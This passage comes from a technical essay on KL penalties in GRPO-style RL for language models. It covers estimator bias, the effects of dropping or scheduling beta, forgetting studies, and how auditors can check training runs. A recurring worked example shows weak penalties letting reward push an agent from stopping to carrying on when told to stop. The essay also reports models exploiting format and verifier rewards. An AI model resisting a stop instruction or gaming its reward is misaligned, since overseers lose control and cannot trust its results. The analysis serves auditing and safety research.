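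A GRPO run can therefore log a correct estimate of reverse KL while penalizing forward KL. For the behaviour that rose from one in a million to one in ten, the derivative of the intended penalty is 11.6 and that of $k_3$ is 1.1. The penalty in use therefore opposes new behaviour about a tenth as strongly as the intended one.

This also changes the switching calculation. With the direction reversed, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as

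$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example of an agent told to stop, suppose the developer rewards B1, one of the two ways of carrying on. At β = 0.5, the intended penalty leaves B1 at 7%. The reversed one lets it reach 51%, and the switch from stopping to carrying on comes at β ≈ 0.52 instead of 0.22. An auditor who puts a GRPO run's β into the usual closed form could conclude that the prior still decides the outcome when the reward already does. (As before, this treats the choice as a single step and ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards.)

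For sequences, a loss that sums token-level terms also ignores how each token affects the divergence at later tokens, so it does not penalize the choice to start an unusual course of action for the KL that follows from it.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares the KL estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$, each either subtracted from the reward or put in the loss, when training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Of the four combinations, only $k_1$ in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the KL over whole responses. With $k_1$ in the loss, several runs became unstable, and with $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β tried. GRPO's arrangement, $k_3$ in the loss, was stable but did worse than $k_1$ in the reward. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher in relative terms by 6% on mathematics and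 19% on college science questions outside the training task. Because the same β can have such different effects, a run's documentation should also name the estimator and say whether it enters the reward or the loss.

### Samples from an older policy

Everything above assumes fresh samples from the policy in training. When GRPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, the later steps use samples from the older policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ estimates neither direction of KL on tokens that were not sampled from the policy in training.

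If the batch was sampled when the policy answered "no" 30% of the time, and it now does so 50% of the time, the average of $k_3$ over that batch is 0.7 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.81 ≈ 0.39, well below the true value of 0.51. The estimate is low because the old policy answered "no" less often, so the batch under-represents the response that has moved furthest.

Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each sample's term by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses

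$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\,\big(u_t-\ln u_t-1\big),\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.7 for "yes" and 0.5/0.3 for "no", and they bring the average back to 0.51. The weighting also corrects the gradient. Because the weight contains $\pi_\theta$, differentiating it restores the term that plain $k_3$ omits, which accounts for the change in how often the policy gives each response. This holds even on fresh samples, where the weight equals 1 but its derivative is not zero. The derivative in the table then becomes the correct 2.20.

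DeepSeek made the change for stability. When a token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference, plain $k_3$ gives it a very large weight in the gradient. If the policy's probability is 1% and the reference's is 90%, then $u=90$. Such tokens rarely appear in a batch, so the updates are noisy. Earlier in 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had identified the missing weight in GRPO and given the same correction in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

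The correction works token by token, so it does not adjust for the old policy having also written the preceding text. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response, but Shah and colleagues point out that this product varies enormously for long responses. If every ratio were 1.01, the weight of a 1,000-token response would be about 21,000. For an audit, it is simpler to draw new samples from the final checkpoint, which makes the weights unnecessary.

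### Weights, entropy and repeated sampling

Other measures need no reference model, or provide information that KL does not. The most direct is to compare the weights before and after training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that RL leaves most weights effectively unchanged, and in some cases changes only 5% of them. This does not necessarily mean that the model has barely changed.

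Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights looked the same after a training step, even though about 99% received a non-zero gradient. The models compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step at the paper's learning rate is about 0.000003, so the BF16 value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. The paper also cites Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when the whole run uses 32-bit numbers.

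Changing only a few parameters can still change behaviour substantially. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters, the KL is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) selected the 0.1% of parameters to which the output was most sensitive before training, and froze the rest. RL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model still achieved 85% of the improvement from full training. Comparing weights can show whether and where two checkpoints differ, but not how differently they behave.

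Entropy, $-\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$, measures how varied a policy's responses are. A steep fall during RL suggests that the policy has settled on a few responses and will explore little. But entropy doesn't depend on which responses those are. On a yes-or-no question, a policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time has the same entropy, 0.33 nats, as one that answers "no" 90% of the time, although the KL between them is 1.76 nats.

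Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The metric helps distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after RL it always solves one and never the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) concerns the dispute over whether RLVR shrinks or expands the range of problems a model can solve.

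An auditor can apply the same measure to unwanted behaviour by counting how often it appears in $k$ samples from each checkpoint. This comes closer than KL to measuring the prior probability of an outcome, which is the quantity in the switching condition. But it needs a reliable test for the behaviour, so the auditor will only find what they thought to look for. KL reflects any change in the probabilities, including changes nobody has identified, but it doesn't distinguish a change of style from a change of aims or show whether the model's reasoning is still legible.

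### Safety scores against KL

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (February 2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues plotted fine-tuned models' safety and helpfulness rewards against their per-token KL from the safety-trained models they started as. They first trained five models for safety with GRPO, four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Mistral model. They then fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no penalty for moving away from the safety-trained model. The settings ranged from gentle to aggressive, with three learning rates, one or two passes through the data, and either full training or LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

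Both rewards fell as KL grew, but they fell less in the larger models. Most runs ended at or below 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models around that point. In a second experiment with 48 settings on Mistral, most runs had a KL between 0.02 and 0.3, and helpfulness again collapsed beyond 0.3.

These distances are large when summed over a whole response. At 0.02 nats per token, a 230-token response has moved 4.6 nats, as much as a complete switch to an outcome that began at 1% probability. At 0.3 nats per token, it has moved 69 nats. The prior may therefore no longer hold even in a run near the bottom of this range. The model stops being useful when it collapses at 0.3, but its choices could have changed well before that.

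Sabbaghi and colleagues measured KL from the safety-trained model, which suits their question of whether later training undoes earlier training. But a policy that loses its safety training may be moving back towards the pretrained model, in which case this KL rises while the distance from the pretrained model shrinks. Their main plots also come from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. In a separate test, they used GRPO to make the models more helpful, and safety scores declined there too. Responses grew longer, and answers to harmful requests became more detailed.

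KL did not determine the safety score. The paper's training method, FRPO, gives extra weight to low-reward responses during safety training so that the reward falls less when the policy later moves. Across the 48 Mistral settings, FRPO models kept higher safety scores than models trained with ordinary GRPO, including at small KL distances.

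## Keeping, weakening or dropping the KL penalty

Developers set the penalty coefficient β before an RL run begins, and many now set it to zero. Several later recipes cite *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, for that choice. *DAPO* describes a complete RL system for long reasoning, including code and data. The team trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. The trained model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics exam, up from 30% in the team's first GRPO run.

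The paper drops the KL penalty and explains why in a few sentences. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from that point anyway, so the paper calls the restriction unnecessary. It also drops the learned reward model, because policies tend to exploit such models. Instead, a rule gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 if not.

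### Do the reasons support the conclusion?

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, a report on a 32-billion-parameter medical model, set the KL coefficient β to 0 partly because the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty. They argue that the penalty fails to prevent divergence and so does nothing. If so, removing it saves some compute but should not improve accuracy. The divergence could also mean that good reasoning requires the policy to move and that the penalty hinders this. In that case, removing the penalty changes the policy, and someone should check what else the penalty was preserving.

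Total distance is also the wrong measure, because KL adds up across the decisions in a response, and the amount one decision adds doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved in others. In the earlier example of an agent told to stop, always choosing a way of carrying on that began at 1% probability adds 4.6 nats, whether or not the model has already moved 50 nats by writing longer proofs. A penalty that fails to preserve the reasoning style could still determine whether the agent stops.

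DAPO's benchmark result does not show whether dropping the KL penalty helps, either. The paper adds its techniques to GRPO one at a time, and the score rises from 30% to 50%, but removing the penalty is not one of those steps. DAPO also started from a pretrained model, which had no safety training to lose. When developers drop the penalty for a model that has already been through post-training, they remove the penalty for undoing that training.

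The argument from rule-based rewards is better. One original purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were reliable, and a program that compares two integers doesn't become unreliable when the text around them gets strange. But it checks only the integers. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Indian entrance exams and found that, when rewarded only for accuracy, it often gave the right answer with too little explanation for a student. They had to add a second reward for the form of the answer.

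Rules about format are easy to exploit. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained vision-language models to answer questions about videos of rooms. One version rewarded the model for putting its observations between tags before answering, but some responses had the tags in an acceptable order with nothing between them. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained extra tags. Their standard KL coefficient was β = 0.0001, so a tiny penalty did not prevent these exploits.

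Keeping the KL penalty takes extra memory and compute. A 32-billion-parameter reference policy takes up about 64 GB in a 16-bit format and has to process every response. Rastogi and colleagues removed the penalty because the policy and the reference together did not fit on their two H100 GPUs. However, they were training LoRA adapters, which made up 0.15% of the parameters, on top of the frozen weights of GPT-OSS-20B. With the adapters switched off, that network is the starting policy, so in principle it could have served as the reference with an extra forward pass and no second copy. Saving memory is also not evidence that the policy would behave the same without the penalty.

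Adly and colleagues also justify dropping the KL penalty by claiming that stable GRPO training doesn't need it. The experiments below give conflicting evidence on this claim.

### How little a small β constrains

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty applies to the KL of the whole response. The starting policy $\pi_0$ has zero KL from itself, so its penalised score is just its average reward. The optimum $\pi^*$ scores at least as well:

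$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

Rearranging gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac1\beta.$$

At β = 0.001, the ceiling on the KL divergence is 1,000 nats, or 300 nats if training raises accuracy from 40% to 70%. The ceiling applies to any policy whose penalised score is no worse than the starting policy's, even if the optimiser doesn't find the optimum.

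This is only an upper limit. With a right-or-wrong reward, the exact optimum is at most 2.3 nats from the starting policy on a problem that the model already solves 10% of the time. But a small β does little to keep the policy from moving further, up to the limit. Take a model whose entropy averages 0.4 nats per token. A typical 1,000-token response then has a log-probability of about −400, and a policy that always wrote that response would be about 400 nats from the start. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this is 0.4. If the memorised response is correct and the starting policy was right half the time, the penalised score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. So reciting one text scores higher than not training at all, though a correct policy that kept its variety would score higher still.

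At β = 0.1, the same recitation would incur a penalty of 40, enough to rule it out under the objective. But the ceiling would still be 10 nats, more than twice what the agent in the example needs to switch from stopping to carrying on.

GRPO changes this calculation in several ways. It averages the KL over tokens, which looks as if it should weaken the penalty by a factor of the response length. In the original token-level version it does not. Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026), in *iGRPO*, write out the gradient for a GRPO variant with the same loss. On a fresh batch, the update changes the log-probability of each sampled token with weight

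$$\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[A+\beta\,(u_t-1)\Big],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage. The length $|y|$ divides both terms, so for responses of equal length the trade-off between reward and total KL stays where β put it. If a recipe averaged only the KL and left the reward term undivided, the penalty really would shrink, and for 4,000-token responses at β = 0.001 the ceiling would be four million nats.

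The formula also shows that the penalty is lopsided when it uses the $k_3$ estimator. Since $u_t$ cannot be negative, the penalty never subtracts more than β from a sampled token's weight, however low the token's probability under the reference policy. At β = 0.001, it can subtract at most 0.001, while a correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 when 4 of 16 responses are correct. The amount the penalty can add has no such limit when a token's probability is near zero under the policy but high under the reference.

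Normalising the advantages weakens the effect of β further. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, the gap between a right and a wrong response becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of 1, which is 2 when half the responses are right and 4.1 when one in sixteen is. At these success rates, the penalty's effective weight is between a half and about a quarter of β. Because $p$ changes during training, there is no single objective to which the 1/β ceiling applies exactly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and Aryabhata 2 subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so with 0-or-1 rewards a given β would weigh at least twice as much in such a recipe as it does with normalised advantages.

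When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero, so only the KL penalty affects the update, pulling the policy back toward the reference model. DAPO discards these prompts to avoid wasting computation. In a recipe that keeps the penalty, the same filter would also discard these updates toward the reference model.

### Experiments that vary β

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four values of the KL coefficient β. In their method, the model first writes several drafts, then sees the best one and writes the responses that GRPO trains on. They trained for one pass over 7,500 mathematics problems. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 69.87% at β = 0, 70.23% at 0.0001, 69.31% at 0.001 and 69.91% at 0.01. The model was presumably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, since the first figure matches the paper's main result for that model. The scores differ by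 less than a point and show no trend as β increases. The team chose β = 0 for simplicity, which is reasonable if only benchmark accuracy matters. But the run was short, so the policy may not have had time to drift in ways that a small penalty would have prevented.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide a more informative comparison because they also measured closeness to the starting model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and recorded how often it solved a problem within four attempts. They then measured how improbable the trained model's reasoning was under the starting model, using the average cross-entropy per token.

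| Training | Solved within four attempts | Starting model's cross-entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| Plain GRPO, step 120 | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as the documented default, the penalty neither lowered accuracy nor measurably kept the reasoning closer to the starting model. At β = 0.1 it kept the reasoning closer, but accuracy was about five points lower. Plain GRPO stopped at step 120 reached the same cross-entropy with a higher score, though the standard errors are around two points and the difference in score could be noise. This resembles the earlier finding on reward-model overoptimisation, where a stronger penalty acted much like stopping sooner. Cross-entropy is an imperfect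 stand-in for KL, because it falls when the policy's own text becomes more predictable.

The last row of the table shows tandem training, which keeps the model close to its starting point in a different way. The model and a frozen copy of its starting version write each response together, and a coin flip at every word decides which of them continues. The reward depends on the joint answer, and only the trained model's tokens contribute to the gradient. Reasoning that the frozen copy can't follow tends to fail, so staying close to the copy helps the model earn reward. The trained model stayed nearly as close to its starting point as with β = 0.1 and was almost as accurate as with plain GRPO.

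Removing the penalty had a larger effect on a vision-language model. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without it. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, the model started at 57.8% and reached 64.1% without the penalty and 60.5% with it. The unpenalised run improved faster at first and then declined, while the penalised one kept improving slowly. The unpenalised model also did worse on general image benchmarks, which the researchers attributed to forgetting. A short run evaluated only on MathVista would have revealed neither the decline nor the worse results on general benchmarks.

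Their remedy was to scale the penalty by difficulty. If $d$ is the share of responses to a prompt that are wrong, a correct response gets β multiplied by

$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}.$$

When seven of eight responses are wrong, the one correct response receives 29% of the usual penalty. The model trained this way reached 66.1% on MathVista, which suggests that the ordinary penalty does most of its harm on problems the current policy rarely solves. But the recipe also loosens the anchor most where the policy is rewarded for something it seldom does, so an auditor who relies on the β in the configuration file would overestimate the penalty on those responses.

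Liao and colleagues found that training collapsed easily with β = 0 and that β = 0.0001 prevented it. Their evidence is a pair of curves for the format reward, which implies that they used the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, since they trained the larger version without that reward. They suggest that the nature of the task may be responsible. A coefficient of 0.0001 allows 10,000 nats under the 1/β ceiling, so it is very unlikely to have worked by limiting total distance. A more likely explanation is that the $k_3$ gradient is unbounded on one side. Even with a tiny β, it becomes large when the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference strongly prefers, such as the tag that should open an answer. DeepSeek blames the same large weights for noisy updates, so they may disturb other runs.

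The penalty can also be temporary. In *RETOOLSQL* (2026), Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues at JPMorganChase trained an agent that answers questions about databases by writing queries, running them and repairing its mistakes. Using Gemma 4 E4B, a small instruction-tuned model, they compared training without a penalty (β = 0) to a schedule that set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. The schedule improved accuracy by about two points. Without any penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps, ending at 0.10 nats, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 nats, and the model was still learning after step 100.

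Here the early penalty aided exploration by keeping the policy varied long enough to find better queries, and the benefit lasted after the penalty ended. But the penalty does not anchor the finished model, because from step 80 the objective has no term that refers to the starting policy. A checkpoint from step 40 and one from the end of such a run therefore need separate audits, even though they come from the same configuration file.

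### A penalty towards the last sampling policy

Some recipes measure the KL term against the policy that generated the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) uses this form in a GRPO baseline on a toy problem, in which a small transformer has to copy a binary sequence in reverse and earns a reward only if every token is right. For sequences of length 7, the baseline got 14.5% wrong with the KL term and 66.6% wrong without it. At length 8, the figures were 27.6% and 92.5%.

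Like the clip, the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the snapshot that generated the responses while GRPO takes several gradient passes over a batch. Even prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, and so provide no reward signal, contribute to this. In a related experiment, Kaddour discarded these groups of responses, and the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. The suggested explanation is that they pull the policy back towards the snapshot on later passes. DAPO gained eight points on AIME from a filter that discards such groups, but it had no KL term, so the filter did not remove any KL penalty.

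None of this limits total movement, because each new batch brings a new snapshot and the KL starts again from zero. Return to the agent told to stop, with the reward on B1, one of the ways of carrying on. With β = 1 and the original policy as reference, the optimum gives B1 a probability of 2.7%, however long training lasts. If the reference is instead the latest snapshot, and training finds the optimum on each batch, every batch multiplies B1's odds against stopping by $e$. B1 is at 60% after five batches and 99.6% after ten. (NVIDIA has used an intermediate arrangement, a small penalty whose reference the developers replace from time to time.)

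A positive KL coefficient in a configuration file therefore doesn't establish that a run has an anchor. The auditor has to check which weights the reference holds and when they change. A logged KL that returns to nearly zero at the start of every batch is a sign that the reference is only a recent snapshot of the policy being trained.

### What current recipes do

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, different domains benefit from different amounts of KL regularisation, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. DeepSeek trains reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment together in one RL stage, so a single run can penalise drift from the reference model on some prompts and not on others.

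The model uses the same weights in every domain, so what it learns from unpenalised mathematics prompts can change its behaviour elsewhere. A penalty on general prompts resists such a change only where it shows up in the model's responses to those prompts. If none of them includes an instruction for an agent to stop halfway through a task, the penalty does not directly protect the model's response to that instruction. An auditor of such a run needs the value of β for each domain and a sample of the prompts it applied to.

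| Recipe | Starting model | Task | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained | Mathematics | None |
| Adly and colleagues (2025) | Qwen3 32B after further fine-tuning | Medical questions | None |
| Liao and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | Questions about videos | β = 0.0001 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) | DeepSeek's own model after distillation from specialists | Reasoning, agents, alignment | Varies by domain; weak or none can suit mathematics |
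| Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2026) | Several models, 7B to 14B | Mathematics | None in the main runs |
| Rastogi and colleagues (2026) | GPT-OSS-20B | Science and mathematics exams | None |
| Kakkar and colleagues (2026) | Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | Database agent | β falls from 0.005 to 0.001 to 0 |

All three of the 2026 recipes here finish without a KL penalty, though three are too few to establish what most developers do. They differ in how long they train without one. Rastogi and colleagues ran about 6,000 steps with no penalty at any point, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues made a single pass over a few thousand problems without it. The longer run gives the policy far more opportunity to move away from its starting point.

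### The switching condition without a penalty

As β falls, a smaller reward gap is enough to reverse the prior's ranking of two outcomes. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 outweighs prior odds of 22,000 to 1.

Small terms in the reward can then have large effects on behaviour. In Aryabhata 2, one factor of the reward is 0.8 if the final answer has between 250 and 499 characters and 1.0 if it has 500 or more. For two otherwise identical correct responses, that is a gap of 0.2. Under the plain objective with β = 0.1, this gap would add 2 nats to the log-odds of the longer answer, though a model that started with a strong preference for short answers could still favour them. At β = 0.001 it would add 200 nats, and at β = 0, as in the actual recipe, the optimum leaves no probability on the shorter answer. The developers wanted fuller explanations, but an unintended gap of the same size would have the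 same effect.

In the example of the agent told to stop, β = 0 is well below the switching point of 0.219. In theory, removing the penalty therefore turns a procedure that was hard to retarget into one as retargetable as Pac-Man's utility maximiser, however strongly the prior favoured stopping.

A real run can reach the optimum only through responses it samples. DAPO samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per step, or 8,192 responses. If a rewarded outcome has a probability of 1% on every prompt, it appears about 80 times in the first step. At a probability of one in a million, it appears about once in 120 steps, and at one in a billion, about once in 120,000. If it is the only success in its group of 16, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, more than twice that of a success in a group where a quarter of the responses are right.

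DAPO also makes it easier for unlikely tokens to become more probable. It raises the upper clip boundary from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token with a probability of 1% can reach 1.28% instead of 1.2% in one batch before the clip applies. If the token moved exactly to the boundary each time, it would pass 50% after 16 batches rather than 22.

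## What holds the policy near its prior without a penalty

A rewarded token can climb from 1% to 50% in 16 batches only if it consistently earns more reward than the alternatives, and in most of what a model writes, no token does. The best argument for dropping the KL penalty is that RL restrains the policy even without it. RL trains on the policy's own responses, so it can reinforce only what the policy already produces, and there is no obvious reason for it to change the relative odds of two responses that earn the same reward. If these restraints are strong, setting β to 0 changes less than the switching condition suggests.

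### Learning a task with little forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without a KL term to supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate correct answers, which in mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1. They then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, common sense and coding. Because the learning rate can favour either learning the new task or retaining earlier abilities, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs.

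As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lost older abilities, most sharply in mathematics. RL also caused less forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and then to open and close drawers.

To find out what governs forgetting, the team used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It had to label images of handwritten digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies were perfect. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the team measured how much of that ability it lost while training on digits alone. When they plotted forgetting against forward KL from the starting model, measured on the digit task, RL and supervised runs followed the same curve, with an R² of 0.96. Reverse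 KL gave an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved gave values between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the fit with KL was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

RL reached a given accuracy on the new task with a smaller KL shift than supervised training did. In the digit task, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would move the network least, and supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. So RL limits forgetting because it tends to find a solution close to the starting network, and supervised training does as well or better when its labels lead to such a solution.

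The gradient shows why RL looks nearby. With rewards of 0 and 1, and $V$ for the policy's current accuracy,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=V\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r=1)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient for imitating the policy's own correct responses. Each update therefore moves the policy toward a version of itself with the wrong responses removed, which is the closest policy that is always right. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the policy toward text from another source, which may be far from what the policy would produce.

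A further experiment on the chemistry questions supports this explanation. An RL variant that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from fixed sets of right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The difference depended on whether the model trained on its own responses.

These runs made only one pass through the data, and the language models had only 3 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off when they repeated the supervised runs at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but they did not repeat the RL runs at those sizes. They say that the behaviour of frontier models is unknown.

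A model can forget little, keeping its general knowledge and coding skill, and still change which outcomes it chooses. Among the policies that earn full reward, RL tends to find the nearest one. In the example of an agent told to stop, if the developer rewards only B1, one way of carrying on, the nearest such policy always chooses B1 and never stops.

### Is KL the right explanation?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training, and directly tested whether the penalty was responsible. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and measured the average drop on other tasks, including two safety datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised training on Countdown raised the Countdown score by 25.5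 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no average drop on the other tasks.

GRPO showed about the same balance of gains and losses without the penalty (β = 0) as with it (β = 0.05), except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore explains little of RL's low forgetting in these runs, which made two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 examples. Runs this short may end before a weak penalty has much effect.

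The link with KL was weaker than in the digit experiment. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, and some pairs of runs were the wrong way round:

| Model | Trained on | Method | KL from starting model | Average drop elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General knowledge | Supervised, own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General knowledge | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
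| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The Llama model in the last row moved more than twenty times as far as the Qwen model in the first, yet its scores on other tasks rose slightly. KL on the training task can help compare methods on one task, but there is no general threshold beyond which a model starts to forget.

In the first row's run, the model forgot far more than under RL, even though it imitated correct answers it had written before training, up to five per question. In principle, these are samples from the nearest always-correct policy, which is the target that should protect it from forgetting. A plausible reason is that five samples poorly represent a distribution over long texts, and two passes at a high learning rate fit the model to those particular texts. The digit task had only ten labels, so the oracle's samples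 could cover the distribution.

When Chen and colleagues generated fresh answers at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared. So resampling from the changing policy matters, as well as starting from the right distribution.

On-policy sampling does not always prevent forgetting. In a simulation with simple two-peaked distributions, RL also began to forget when the researchers moved the new target further from anything the starting policy produced. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, report a possible drawback of removing the penalty when training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Without it, GRPO received more reward in training but scored 25.8% on the test problems instead of 26.6%, and 70.1% instead of 71.4% with 256 attempts. The test differences are small compared with the variation between repeats, so the higher training reward is clearer evidence that the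 penalty was restraining the policy.

### Responses that earn the same reward

Dymetman showed that when all accepted responses earn the same reward and β is close to zero, the best policy is nearly the prior with the rejected responses filtered out.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this to mistakes in the verifier. Suppose the prior gives the correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier mistakenly accepts 10%, and other wrong answers 60%. The filter turns this into 75% correct and 25% mistakenly accepted. A quarter of accepted responses are wrong both before and after training, so on this account the model's reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task) comes from the prior. This is only mildly reassuring, because the mistakenly accepted answer rises from 10% to 25% of all responses.

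The objective favours the filtered prior only if β is positive, however small. At β = 0, all policies whose outputs are always accepted score equally, so which one the model reaches depends on the path of training.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, draw the contrast for reasoning strategies. With a vanishing penalty, the strategies that survive keep the base model's odds. With none, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were likeliest at the start. An equation from Li and colleagues shows how this happens. If each response has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient, the odds between two accepted responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ change at a rate proportional to

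$$\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)(1-V),$$

where $V$ is again the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The likelier response gains on the other, although both earn the same.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and all the wrong answers are treated as one response at 70%. Under this rule, the odds between the correct answers rise from 2 to 1 to about 5 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90%, and 14 to 1 at 99%. A filter would have left them at 2 to 1. In real runs, sampling noise can speed up the collapse or shift it towards the answer that started at 10%.

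This seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, which contains a theorem that policy gradients converge to the nearest full-reward policy even without a penalty. But the theorem assumes that each round of training fits its filtered target almost exactly, and that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family. An ordinary gradient step moves the policy only part of the way to the target, and moves it further on responses that are already common. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that neural networks do not generally meet the second condition.

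The prior therefore still influences the choice between equally rewarded behaviors when β is 0, often more strongly than it should. It determines which behavior becomes dominant but no longer keeps the less likely ones from disappearing. An auditor may find that a rare but harmless habit has disappeared even though the reward never penalized it.

### When one prompt's reward changes another's answer

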